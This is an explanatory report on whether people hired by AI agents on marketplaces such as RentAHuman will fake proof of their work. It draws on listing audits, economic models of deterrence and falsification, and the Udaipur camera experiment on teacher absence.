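# Will people hired by AI agents fake proof of their work? What experiments on monitoring workers predict

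## How AI agents hire people and ask for proof

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps and operates other software. Agents can write code, send email and spend money, but they have no bodies, so they need people for physical jobs. Since February 2026, a few online marketplaces have let agents hire people for such jobs. The best known is RentAHuman, a San Francisco company. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes tasks ranging from walking dogs to reporting how food tastes. The worker does the job, sends evidence such as a photograph, and collects the fee.

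An agent that hires in this way cannot watch the work, so it has to rely on the evidence the worker sends. No published study appears to have measured whether, or how often, workers on these markets fake that evidence. Employers and governments have faced a similar problem for decades with teachers, nurses, drivers and inspectors whom nobody could supervise in person. Researchers have run experiments that monitored these workers with cameras, GPS trackers, fingerprint readers and audits, and the results are the closest available guide to what people hired by AI agents will do.

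### From posting to payment

Suppose a company that publishes an online map wants to know whether a certain shop is still open. Its agent posts the task through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands by which one program operates another. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a third-party profile from July 2026, lists two ways for an agent to reach RentAHuman: an ordinary web API and a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects language models to outside tools. The agent can search profiles, post a "bounty" (a public advertisement for a paid task), message applicants and book one. It then puts the fee into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the buyer approves the work. It can pay by card or in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and the platform has spending controls for agents' wallets. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman Bookings API*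 documents only four commands, which create a booking, list bookings, check a booking's status and update a booking.

An AI agent can hire someone without a person operating the buyer's side. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that the agent usually works for a company or developer who connected it to the platform.

Before its launch, a smaller service called rentme advertised the whole process with a task much like the shop one. An agent offers 250 rand to anyone who will verify the opening hours of a café in Cape Town. The service shows each applicant's rating and distance from the café. The agent accepts one, the service holds the reward, the worker sends photographs and status updates, and a final command releases the money. RentAHuman's slogan for the same sequence is "Prompt. Proof. Payment." The customer names the task, the place and the proof wanted,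 picks a worker (or lets an agent pick), and compares the evidence with the task before releasing the fee.

*Proof of completion* is the evidence a worker submits to show that a task was done, such as a photo, a location record, or a receipt. The *verification rubric* is the written list of conditions the proof must meet before the worker is paid. For the shop, it might require a photograph of the front with the name legible, taken on a weekday between ten and noon. The *verifier*, which may be a person or an AI model, applies the rubric to the proof.

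Markets differ in who checks the proof. Glama, a directory of tools for agents, lists a Russian market where the agent itself reviews the worker's photo, text or file, and the worker is paid as soon as the agent approves it. Whop's *Run a bounty program* describes a system in which outside software can post a bounty and read the queue of submissions, but a submission can only be approved or denied in Whop's own dashboard. Some tasks come with hardly any proof to review. In a sample exchange on Glama, for a market called Reverse Centaur, an agent offers $3 to find out whether a café is open and serves oat milk lattes. A worker replies that it is and it does, and the agent tells its user that this is confirmed, with no evidence beyond the worker's word.

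A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. *False acceptance* is paying for work that was not done, and *false rejection* is refusing to pay for work that was done. A stricter rubric will usually reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections.

### Fabrication, rubric gaming and exemptions

In the shop example, one worker never leaves home and sends a photograph that does not show the shop as it was that morning. This is *fabrication*, which means submitting evidence of work that did not take place. Most people have this in mind when they worry about faked proof.

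Another worker goes to the shop at half past ten on a Tuesday and takes a sharp, genuine photograph of the front from across the road, with the name legible. The worker does not try the door, which has been locked for a month. The photograph meets every condition in the rubric, so the map company wrongly concludes that the shop is open. This is *rubric gaming*, which means doing what the rubric checks while neglecting the purpose of the task. A better detector of forged images would not help, because the photograph is real. The worker may not even be dishonest, since anyone who is in a hurry and reads the instructions literally will take the same picture.

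A third worker sends no photograph, explaining that the street was closed or that the owner objected to being photographed. If the requester accepts the explanation and pays anyway, the worker has received an *exemption*, an approved excuse that lets missing proof count as if the work had been done. Exemptions are necessary because streets do sometimes close, but workers who can easily get excuses approved can also use them to get paid without doing the work. The payment record will show a completed task whether the excuse was true or false.

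The map company could catch all of these with an *independent check*, meaning information about the work that the worker did not produce and could not prepare for. It could telephone the shop or send a second person unannounced. Sending a second person to every shop would mean paying twice for the same information, so in practice the company can check only a sample.

### What the listings ask for

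Two studies have systematically examined what requesters on these markets ask for. The larger, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), is an audit of all 981 listings returned by searches of RentAHuman and a rival, Human Pages, on 31 May 2026. All but one came from RentAHuman. The audit excluded promotional posts, people advertising their own services, and records that asked nobody to do anything, which left 779 eligible listings. Two coders independently marked whether each listing had any of 13 features: eleven kinds of evidence, repeated checks over time, and action in the physical world. A third coder, who could see both sets of answers, settled disagreements.

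Physical action appeared in 48.5% of the eligible listings. The commonest form of evidence was plain written text, at 57.8%, followed by photographs at 37.1%, proof of identity at 30.9% and video at 26.6%. Only 10.7% asked for proof of location. (An earlier round of coding had put location at 25.9% of all the records, because it mixed up "go somewhere" with "prove where you were".)

Of the listings, 378 required someone to act in the physical world and 83 included a request for evidence of where the worker had been, so at least 295 of the physical tasks (78%) had no such request. Many of these probably called for a photograph or video instead. A photograph can show what a place looks like without establishing who was there or when, so checking the work depends heavily on whether the verifier can work that out.

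The coders did not separate photos that are evidence of the work from photos that are the work itself, so 37.1% should not be read as the share of tasks in which a photo serves as a check on the worker. A robotics company that pays for pictures of kitchens can at least inspect what it bought, because the pictures are the product. When the map company pays for a picture of a shop, it relies on the picture as evidence of something it cannot see. Faking matters in both cases but is much harder to notice in the second, and we cannot tell from the audit how many listings were of that kind.

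YeckehZaare also combined the features into a score from 0 to 5 for how much a listing demands of the worker, and 56.2% of eligible listings scored 4 or 5. Those listings used 154 different combinations of requirements. The market has no standard set of proof requirements, and requesters more or less make up their own.

The other study, which is earlier and more concerned with crime, is Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). They downloaded the 303 bounties publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site launched. Excluding two joke listings at around a million dollars, the median price was $25 per worker, and 37.5% of bounties offered less than $10. Payments this small limit what anyone will spend on verification, since a $10 independent check adds 40% to the cost of a $25 task.

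Some of these bounties are real versions of the shop example. An automated system posted seven tasks asking workers to telephone an organisation. In one case, it wanted to confirm the opening hours of a public institution. The worker had to submit the number dialled, the time of the call and the exact hours to a web address that fed the answers directly into the requester's software. Mehta and Deshkumar infer that no human reviewed them. If they are right, the system would have processed an invented answer in the same way as a careful one, unless it ran a check that the listing did not mention. Another account, which used the display name "Claude", asked for photographs with their GPS data intact, so at least some requesters had thought about the risk of invented answers.

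In a single test of the worker's side, Mehta or Deshkumar applied for a bounty that paid for following an Instagram page, followed the page, and submitted a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. They call this pattern "engage-then-ghost", meaning that the requester gets what it wanted at the application stage, before it owes anything. They suspect it is widespread because 35 of the 37 bounties marked "completed" recorded no worker as hired. That evidence is suggestive at best, since a requester who lost interest and closed the listing, or who found someone elsewhere, would leave the same record. A single test also can't show how often this happens. Still, it shows that workers have reasons for distrust too, and those who expect honest work to go unpaid have less reason to do it honestly.

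Neither study observed any submissions from ordinary workers. YeckehZaare read 779 advertisements, 404 of which the requesters or the platform had already cancelled. Mehta and Deshkumar read advertisements and submitted one screenshot of their own. The studies show what requesters ask for and roughly what they pay. It remains unknown how much of the proof was genuine, how often verifiers rejected it, and whether they were right to do so.

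### Who is doing the hiring

The idea of software hiring people brought RentAHuman a great deal of press. The evidence suggests that people do most of the hiring there.

In the May snapshot, the requester was labeled human on 676 of the eligible listings, an agent or bot on 72, and "other" on 31. If these labels are accurate, agents posted about 9% of the listings. The labels are weak evidence, however, because users choose them or the platform assigns them, and nobody verifies them. They were also nearly useless in February, when Mehta and Deshkumar found the label "human" on 300 of 303 bounties, including every one that had arrived through the API or MCP.

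Mehta and Deshkumar used a better clue, the account identifier, whose prefix depends on how the poster logged in. By that measure, 99 bounties (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, 52 by API key and 47 by MCP, and the other 204 came through the website. This measure is also inconclusive, because a person can use an API key and a bot can drive a web browser. The busiest MCP account posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is some evidence of automated posting. But launch week attracted many experimenters, and the programmatic share fell to 24.3% afterward. Both studies suggest that software posts a minority of listings, perhaps between a tenth and a third, and that the share in which an agent decided on its own to hire somebody is smaller and unknown.

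Do agents ask for different proof? YeckehZaare compared the two labelled groups.

| Requirement | All 779 eligible listings | Human label (676) | Agent or bot label (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical action | 48.5% | 44.7% | 75.0% |
| Photo proof | 37.1% | 35.1% | 56.9% |
| Repeated checks over time | 19.4% | 17.3% | 38.9% |
| Location proof | 10.7% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

This pattern may well not hold up, though it would be worrying if it did, because the agent-labelled listings most often involve work out in the world and least often require workers to report where they went. The 72 listings came from only 20 display names, so a few busy requesters can swing any figure. When YeckehZaare removed the largest cluster of agent-labelled listings that shared a name, the difference in repeated checks reversed, to 8.3% against 16.6%. Research fieldwork also made up 41.7% of the agent-labelled group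 and 7.8% of the other, so part of the contrast is between kinds of task. YeckehZaare treats the whole comparison as a hypothesis to test on a new sample.

It is harder to establish how much work people get through RentAHuman. The platform claimed 539,000 registered workers two weeks after launch (Mehta and Deshkumar), more than 776,000 in July (JURIST), and 787,000 profiles on 3 December (its homepage). The rush to sign up seems to be over, and the early totals are doubtful. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, in which a researcher downloaded the platform's unprotected data in February. More than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings. Three people who had publicly said that a bot hired them through the site admitted that they had approached the bot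 themselves and dealt with it on X. This account is second-hand, and Artificial Studio uses it to advertise the AI tools it sells. But it fits with a separate leak. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* counted 187,714 exposed addresses in March, far fewer than the number of profiles the company was claiming.

The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises a two-day trial by Reece Rogers of *WIRED*. Rogers set a rate of $5 an hour, but no bots contacted him. When he applied for tasks instead, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI startup, and sent ten messages within 24 hours when he hesitated. A few weeks after the launch, Futurism found more jobs on the site, typically holding up signs in public places.

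Since then the company has moved towards more ordinary customers. The three-person firm's launch statement, *RentAHuman*, on the site of the startup investor Y Combinator, describes in-store photographs, data collection for AI and robotics companies, and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. The company's homepage now offers sign campaigns and user testing to anyone with a budget. RentAHuman's rivals are tiny. When YeckehZaare looked again in August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four. WinFuture's *Airbnb, Uber und Co* (2026) reported in November, from figures at Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb, that hardly anyone uses agents for real transactions elsewhere either.

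The market in which agents hire people is therefore small, and it may not yet have produced enough completed work to study. But a person who posts a task and has an AI model check the photographs relies on reported proof just as an agent does.

### Why experiments on other workers are the best substitute

A platform cannot determine how often workers fake proof just by counting the submissions its verifiers reject. Suppose verifiers reject ten submissions in every hundred. Workers may have fabricated ten, all of which were caught, or fifty, of which one in five was caught. Or every worker may have been honest, and ten lost their pay to false rejections. The platform's records would look the same in each case, because a fake that passes is recorded as completed work. Distinguishing these cases requires an independent check.

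Comparing tasks that demand a lot of proof with tasks that demand little would not help much either, because requesters who insist on video probably differ in other ways from those who accept a sentence. They may pay more, set harder tasks, or have had trouble with workers before. If their results are worse, the video requirement could be the cause, or the requesters could have started requiring video because of earlier trouble.

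A *randomised evaluation* avoids this problem by assigning the monitoring at random. Researchers might take a hundred rural clinics, give fingerprint readers to fifty chosen by lottery, and leave the rest unchanged. Because only chance decided which clinics got a reader, the two groups will on average be similar at the start in every respect, including ones nobody measured, such as how conscientious the nurses are. If attendance later differs by more than luck would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the readers.

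To detect faking, researchers need both the lottery and an independent measure of the work, typically from visitors who turn up unannounced at clinics in both groups. If the fingerprint log shows a nurse at work on a day when the visitor found the room empty, someone has cheated. If the log correctly shows the nurse was present but the patients are no better off, the system recorded the wrong thing. If the log is full of gaps that a supervisor has excused, the exemptions were the weak point. RentAHuman has published no data that would allow any of these comparisons.

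How far these results apply to people hired by AI agents is a matter of judgement. A schoolteacher has a salary, a supervisor, perhaps a union, and years in the same post, whereas a worker on RentAHuman may do a single $25 job for a stranger and never return. Such a worker has less to lose if caught, so fabrication may be more common. But nobody on the platform has spent years building a relationship with a supervisor who approves their excuses, so exemptions may matter less. The monitoring experiments also relied mostly on people to judge the evidence and act on it, whereas an agent may use a model for this. Newer experiments on people who know that an AI is judging them, and tests of how accurately AI verifiers spot faked evidence, partly address this difference.

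## What economic theory predicts about faked evidence

Economists usually assume that people compare what cheating pays with what honesty pays and choose whichever pays more. This is a crude account of why anyone fakes a photograph, but it gives numerical predictions that can be compared with what real people do.

### The worker's choice

In the earlier example, an agent offers a worker pay of *w* = $25 to find out whether a shop is open. Doing the job costs the worker *c*, say $15 in bus fares and time. Faking the evidence costs *f*, say $1 for a few minutes' effort. The verifier catches a fake with probability *p*, in which case the worker loses the pay and suffers a further penalty *F*, such as a fine or a ban. The verifier wrongly rejects honest work with probability *r*.

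On average, honest work yields (1 − r)w − c, and faking yields (1 − p)w − f − pF. Honesty pays at least as well as faking when

p(w + F) ≥ c − f + rw.

The left side is what someone who fakes can expect to lose by being caught. The right side is what they save by skipping the work, plus the pay an honest worker can expect to lose to mistaken rejections.

If the verifier never rejects honest work and there is no further penalty, faking saves the worker $14 and getting caught costs $25. The verifier then has to catch at least 56% of fakes (14/25) to remove the gain from faking. Adding a penalty worth $50 lowers that to about 19% (14/75). The table also covers the case in which the verifier rejects one honest submission in ten.

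| Share of fakes the verifier must catch | No penalty beyond lost pay | Further penalty worth $50 |
|---|---|---|
| No false rejections | 56% | 19% |
| 10% false rejections | 66% | 22% |

The $25 was the median pay on RentAHuman, and the other figures are illustrations. A task with a longer journey would need a better verifier.

Extra proof helps only if it adds more to the cost of faking than to the cost of honest work. Suppose the requester asks for a video, which takes an honest worker another $2 of time but costs $6 to fake. The saving from faking falls from $14 to $10, so the verifier needs to catch 40% of fakes instead of 56%. If the video added $2 to both costs, the verifier would still need to catch 56%, and honest workers would be $2 worse off. Higher pay also helps, because people who fake have more to lose. If the same job paid $40 and required no video, the verifier would need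 to catch only 35%.

The same arithmetic applies to false excuses. If writing one costs a worker $1 and the requester accepts nine in ten, the worker earns $21.50 on average, compared with $10 for going to the shop. Workers willing to cheat will choose whichever option pays best, so the weakest check largely determines how much cheating there is.

### Deterrence and lost future work

This model's reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. They don't have to calculate perfectly or know the exact odds. On this assumption, people offend less when conviction is more likely, punishment is harsher, or legal work pays better.

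Becker also concluded that if offenders care only about the average outcome and not about risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them enormously. This is because catching people takes police and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. In the shop example, a verifier that caught 1% of fakes would need a penalty of $1,375, which a platform is unlikely to collect from a stranger over a $25 job. Becker raised the possibility that judges and juries would be unwilling to convict under such a policy. Similarly, a supervisor who must sack a colleague over one false photograph may prefer to approve an excuse.

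Experienced judges tend to think that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's framework, certainty deters more only for people who like risk. Becker cited estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, based on American state data on seven felonies, that usually found a larger effect from the probability of conviction than from the severity of punishment. Comparisons between states can't establish which deters more, because states that convict more offenders differ in many other ways.

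For someone hired online, the penalty is mostly lost future work. An honest worker clears $10 on each shop visit, so losing five such jobs, with nothing as good to replace them, amounts to the $50 in the table. A ban costs almost nothing to a worker who never meant to return or who can sign up again under another name. A nurse whose post is worth $5,000 more than the next best job has much more to lose. If faking one day's attendance saves the nurse $14 of effort and detection always leads to dismissal, a detection rate of 0.3% is enough to deter it. Widespread faking among salaried staff would therefore suggest that employers do not act on what they find, or that staff do not expect them to.

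The prospect of future work also makes a successful fake more valuable. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, analysed an employer who keeps testing someone on probation before deciding whether to hire or fire them. A bad candidate can put effort into imitating a good one. The employer has to deter this, which limits how intensively they can test, because a candidate would put a great deal of effort into faking a result that decides everything at once.

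### Why rejecting honest work encourages faking

An honest worker spends the $15 before learning whether the verifier will accept the evidence. False rejections reduce the expected reward for honest work but not for faking. If rejection carries no further penalty, the condition for honesty becomes p ≥ (c − f)/w + r, where r is the false rejection rate, so each additional percentage point of false rejection requires another percentage point of detection. A stricter verifier that catches five more fakes in every hundred but rejects eight more honest submissions in every hundred makes faking more attractive.

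Honest workers may also leave. At a false rejection rate of 40%, actually going to the shop earns nothing on average, while faking the trip with a 50% chance of detection still earns $11.50. The workers who stay will then be disproportionately those willing to fake.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, studied the equivalent problem in courts, where convicting innocent people weakens the incentive to obey the law. In their model, the wrongly convicted receive the same punishment as the guilty. The marketplace equivalent would be a rating that drops after any rejection, deserved or not. If honest workers who are wrongly rejected also bear the $50 penalty, the required detection rate in the bottom right of the table rises from 22% to 29%.

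The theory implies that, for people who dislike risk, wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more than wrongful acquittal does. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this in two laboratory experiments in which participants could steal from one another under different probabilities of each mistake. Both mistakes weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the expected benefit of stealing constant, so participants seem to have been responding to that benefit rather than to a particular aversion to injustice.

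Lando, whom Rizzolli and Stanca cite, objected that some wrongful convictions have no such effect. If the police arrest the wrong person for a burglary, that person could have been arrested whether or not they were a burglar themselves. The objection has some force for platforms that suspend accounts by mistake. It does not apply when a verifier rejects a genuine photograph, because the worker runs that risk only by doing the work.

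### Effort moves to what the rubric records

The model so far treats work as either done or not done, but the worker who photographs the locked shop from across the road has done part of it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why paying for the recorded part of a job can lead workers to do the rest less well.

Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the work is careful. In this model, the builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and is happy to divide them as the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for punctuality, only the hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the builder stops spending any on care. If a careless job is worthless, the owner does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the builder is indifferent to risk.

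That result depends on the strong assumptions that time spent on one activity comes directly out of time for the other, that the unmeasured activity is indispensable, and that people do some work without any incentive. More generally, rewarding an activity is less worthwhile when the activities competing with it for the worker's attention are harder to measure.

When doing one activity makes the other easier, the advice reverses and the reward for the measured one should be stronger. The shop visit is partly like this. Most of the $15 pays for the trip, and trying the door takes only a second more, so requiring a photograph that forces the worker to go there may well improve the answer. A camera that gets a teacher into the classroom could also lead to more teaching, though the teacher could still sit there and do nothing. Whether monitoring attendance helps pupils or patients depends on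 how much of the remaining work is easy once the person is there.

A fixed wage is also a poor remedy for fabrication. If the map company paid every worker $25 whatever they sent in, a purely selfish worker would stay home. Holmstrom and Milgrom can recommend a fixed wage because they assume their builders are willing to work anyway. That assumption is reasonable for some employees but risky for a stranger hired through a website.

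### When faking is costly

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. She altered the evidence itself, which goes further than neglecting what the test left out. Another branch of theory covers how to design contracts and tests when people can alter evidence but lose something by doing so.

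*Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) is an early analysis of this problem. One party has an uncertain income and wants insurance from another who can bear the risk. Both can see the income, but the insured party can spend resources to make it look different. Among contracts that give nobody a reason to falsify, the best one sets the same payment for all low incomes. Above a certain point, the payment changes by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of reported income. This keeps the gain from falsifying below its cost.

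Paying for work is different, because the outcome depends on effort as well as luck. Suppose the map company tried to reduce the temptation to fake by paying $10 regardless and another $15 only on proof. A worker caught faking would lose less, so the detection rate needed to keep workers honest would rise from 56% to 93%.

Lacker and Weinberg also showed that the best contract may allow some falsification. *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021) cites a similar result by Crocker and Slemrod, that preventing all manipulation is prohibitively expensive when small lies cost little. A requester who insists on zero fakes may therefore spend more on prevention than the last few fakes would cost.

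*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models the situation closest to a verification rubric. In its example, a car maker can rig the emissions test its vehicles must pass. The car maker always wants approval, while the regulator wants to approve only cars that meet the standard. The regulator announces the test in advance. Rigging costs more the further the false reading is from the true one, but one large falsification never costs more than reaching the same reading in smaller steps.

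The best test sets its pass mark above the standard the regulator needs cars to meet. If approval is worth $25 to the car maker, the regulator can raise the pass mark until a car that only just fails the true standard would need $25 of rigging to reach it. Makers of cars below the true standard then gain nothing by cheating. Cars that meet the true standard but fall short of the raised mark need less than $25 of rigging, so their makers pay for it and pass. The test therefore passes all the cars that meet the true standard and no others, although some of them pass by cheating.

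This works perfectly only when rigging is expensive enough. At intermediate costs, the regulator has to approve some bad cars, because a chance of passing honestly stops their makers from rigging the test. At low costs, it must also reject some good ones. If rigging costs nothing, even counting fines and damage to reputation, the regulator learns nothing from the test. The only remedy then is to detect the rigging itself.

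A rubric that requires a photograph and a receipt, when the photograph would be enough, has a similar effect. A worker who went to the shop and lost the receipt may fake one. Because the visit took place, this is not fabrication, and a count of altered documents would overstate the number of jobs left undone. The analogy is imperfect because Perez-Richet and Skreta take the quality of the car as given, whereas a worker decides whether to go to the shop, and a stricter rubric may affect that decision too.

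### Many people stay honest when cheating would pay

People's behavior differs from the basic model, in which everyone would fake at a detection rate of 55% and nobody would at 57%. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, a person rolls a die in private, reports the number, and is paid more for a higher one. Researchers can't prove that any individual lied, but they can compare the group's reports with what chance would produce. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. When the most they could claim was $1, they took home an average of 62 cents. Raising the stakes as much as 500-fold made little difference.

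Some of this honesty may come from concern for other people or for appearances. *Why do people tell the truth?* (López-Pérez and Spiegelman, 2012) tested whether people also dislike lying itself. In its experiment, no other motive in the literature predicted any truth-telling, yet more than a third of participants told the truth.

This is strong evidence against pure selfishness, but it does not show that three-quarters of photographs will be genuine. Reporting a die roll truthfully means giving up money but takes no effort, whereas an honest shop visit also takes an afternoon. Abeler and colleagues left out studies in which people could choose whether to take part after learning the rules. Everyone on a marketplace makes that choice, and people who are comfortable with faking can look for tasks with weak checks.

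To account for honesty, we can add a cost of lying, *h*, which varies from person to person. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) similarly lets the cost of falsification depend on a person's skill at gaming and discomfort with lying. The condition becomes p(w + F) ≥ c − f − h + rw. Someone who would pay $14 or more to avoid lying does the shop visit even if nobody checks. At a detection rate of 20%, with no penalty or false rejections, people who would pay less than $9 to avoid lying will fake, and at 40% only those who would pay less than $4 will. Because *h* varies, faking declines gradually as checks improve.

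Discomfort with lying probably deters fabrication more than it deters rubric gaming. A person who would never forge an image might readily send a genuine photograph taken from across the road.

Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why they tell the truth. The results fitted two motives, wanting to be honest and wanting to look honest. People exaggerated less when the experimenters could later find out what they had really drawn, even though the procedure was designed to reassure them that lying would have no consequences. Raising the frequency of the high-paying result from 10% to 60%, which made reporting it less suspicious, increased the share who lied by almost 30 percentage points. A false report of success would likewise attract little suspicion on a platform where nearly every worker reports success.

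### When monitoring undermines honesty

Intrinsic motivation, the satisfaction people get from the work itself, lowers the cost of doing it. If a worker's enjoyment of the trip is worth $5 to them, *c* falls to $10 and the required detection rate falls to 36%. *Crowding out* is the idea that rewards, checks and threats can destroy this motivation, for instance because workers take them as a sign of distrust or start to treat honesty as a financial decision.

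Suppose a worker would give up $15 to avoid lying, and so does the job even with no checks. The company then introduces a check that catches 30% of fakes. The check insults the worker, who would now give up only $5 to avoid lying, and faking becomes worth $1.50 more than doing the job. A check that caught 50% of fakes would restore honest work. Weak monitoring can therefore be worse than none, and moderate monitoring may only restore the honest work the company used to get without paying for checks.

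The evidence for crowding out in deterrence is weaker than the evidence for honesty. Rizzolli and Stanca describe a theft experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair in which participants stole less when there was a small chance of detection than when the expected sanction was larger, unless the sanction was severe enough to deter them. The result fits what crowding out predicts, but the participants were students playing for small sums. An employer provided a test closer to ordinary work by varying how often it checked call-centre staff for cheating.

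### What experiments can test

Finding more photographs or fuller attendance records after monitoring begins does not distinguish between these theories. In an experiment with random assignment and unannounced visits, the following patterns would distinguish between them.

1. If deterrence explains the effect, cameras and trackers will change behaviour only where workers believe that pay or jobs depend on the evidence. Any improvement should fade once they learn that nobody acts on it.
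2. If effort moves to what the rubric records, visitors will find the recorded activity improving while the unrecorded ones that compete with it get worse. Where attendance makes the rest of the job easy, both should improve.
3. If workers choose the cheapest way to cheat, making photographs or fingerprints harder to fake will produce more excuses, and the gains will be largest where supervisors cannot easily grant them.
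4. If false rejection weakens the reward for honesty, a system that often fails to recognise genuine work will lead to more faking or more resignations, even when it catches fakes well.
5. If many people dislike lying, some will do the work with no checks, and faking among the others will fall gradually as detection improves. Rubric gaming should be commoner than outright fabrication.
6. If monitoring crowds out motivation, lightly monitored workers will do less of the very activity under observation than workers whom nobody monitors. Simple deterrence cannot produce that result.

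## Experiments with photographs

In the early 2000s, the charity Seva Mandir ran about 150 small schools in villages around Udaipur, in Rajasthan, India. Each had one classroom, about 20 children and one local teacher, so it closed whenever the teacher stayed at home. Supervisors couldn't visit often because the villages were too scattered. They scolded teachers who were frequently absent and threatened to dismiss them, but absence remained high.

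Seva Mandir then tried paying teachers based on photographs. The trial is especially useful for predicting how often workers will fake proof because researchers compared the photographs with what visitors saw at the same schools on the same days.

### Sealed cameras in Udaipur

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) evaluated the scheme, which began in September 2003. Seva Mandir chose 120 schools and picked 60 of them by lottery to receive cameras. Seven schools closed for unrelated reasons before it announced the programme, leaving 57 with cameras and 56 for comparison.

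Teachers with cameras had to get a pupil to photograph them with the class at the start and end of each school day. The film cameras recorded the date and time of each picture. Heavy tape covered the buttons that set the clock, and a seal would show if anyone had tampered with them. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. School lasted six hours, so a teacher could miss an hour and the day would still count.

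For a month with *d* valid days, a teacher's pay in rupees was

500 + 50 × max(0, d − 10).

Seva Mandir automatically counted holidays and training days, about three a month, as valid. Teachers earned 1,000 rupees (about $23) for 20 valid days, 1,300 for 26, and 500 for ten or fewer. Teachers in the comparison schools received 1,000 rupees regardless of attendance, along with the usual reminder that they could lose their jobs for missing too many days. Seva Mandir dismissed nobody during the study.

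A separate team made an unannounced visit to every school once a month. The researchers promised teachers not to share the results with Seva Mandir, so teachers had no financial reason to prepare for these visits. Over 30 months, the visitors found teachers absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% of the time in the comparison schools. Duflo and colleagues give inconsistent figures for absence before the programme, 44% in one passage and about 35% in another, but the result does not depend on them because the camera schools were chosen by lottery.

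None of the teachers with cameras were away on more than half of the visits, while almost a quarter of the comparison teachers were. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. In the camera schools, 26% of pupils moved on to an ordinary government school, which required passing a test, compared with 16% in the comparison schools.

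The visitors also recorded whether children were sitting in the classroom, whether the blackboard had writing on it, and whether the teacher was talking to the pupils. These are crude measures of teaching, but teachers could not change them before the visitor saw them. When the schools were open, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as those without. Paying for attendance did not lead them to neglect the rest of the job, as can happen in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. Teaching was probably little extra trouble once they had made the journey.

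### Pay or surveillance?

No school received cameras without the new pay rule, so simply comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of money from the effect of being watched. But the pay rule provides a test, because the financial incentive can change when a new month begins. Suppose a teacher has been ill and has only five valid days with five working days left in the month. Even perfect attendance would bring the total only to ten, so those last days earn nothing extra. The count restarts the next month, and each day could help the teacher pass the threshold.

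Duflo and colleagues found that teachers in this position were more likely to come to work once the new month began, while teachers who had already passed ten days showed no such increase. The cameras were in use in both months, so surveillance alone can't easily explain the difference. In a statistical model of teachers' decisions, built on the same pattern, pay accounted for the whole attendance gap between camera and comparison schools.

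Fear of a reprimand based on monthly totals, which would reset on the same date, seems a less likely explanation. Seva Mandir's head of education said that the organisation judged teachers on a year or more of attendance, and teachers in the comparison schools showed no pattern by day of the month. The evidence supports deterrence theory's prediction that recording behaviour works when the record has consequences.

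According to the model, Seva Mandir could also have got the same attendance for 22% less money by raising the threshold to 21 days and paying 75 rupees for each day beyond it. This calculation assumes that teachers choose only between working and staying at home. If they could also fake a day, a bonus of 75 rupees would make each faked day worth 50% more to them.

Seva Mandir kept the cameras in the same schools after the trial. When the researchers returned for a year from September 2006, attendance was 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the others. The gap had narrowed from 21 points to 11, which is still large given that teachers had had several years to learn to get around the scheme. J-PAL, the research centre that helped to run the study, gives a gap of 15 points for almost the same period in its summary *Solving Absenteeism, Raising Test Scores* (2008).

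### When the photographs and the visits disagreed

For 1,337 of the unannounced visits, the researchers also had camera records for the same school and day.

| Visitor's finding | Photographic record | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the photographs | Agreed with the visitor | 80% |
| School open | Day not valid | 13% |
| School closed | Day valid, with the teacher absent between the two photographs | 4% (54 visits) |
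| School closed | Day valid, but the visit came after closing time or a time was missing | 3% (34 visits) |

Teachers who were at work failed the rubric about three times as often as absent teachers passed it (13% of visits against 4%). The 13% is an upper limit on false rejections as a share of visits, because some of the failures were correct. Many of the invalid days had photographs less than five hours apart, and some of those teachers must have opened late or gone home early. Others may have worked a full day and had it rejected for a missing photograph or a headcount of seven. J-PAL reports that some teachers initially resisted the scheme because an invalid picture meant no pay even for a day they had worked.

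These percentages also need converting before they can be compared with the theory, which concerns the share of *honest* work that a verifier rejects and the share of *missing* work that it accepts. If the overall absence rate of 21% applies to these visits, the visitors found roughly 280 schools closed and 1,060 open. The rubric then failed about 16% of the open days and passed about 19% of the closed ones, counting only the 54 clear cases. These error rates are similar, so the rubric wrongly failed more days than it wrongly passed mainly because most teachers were working.

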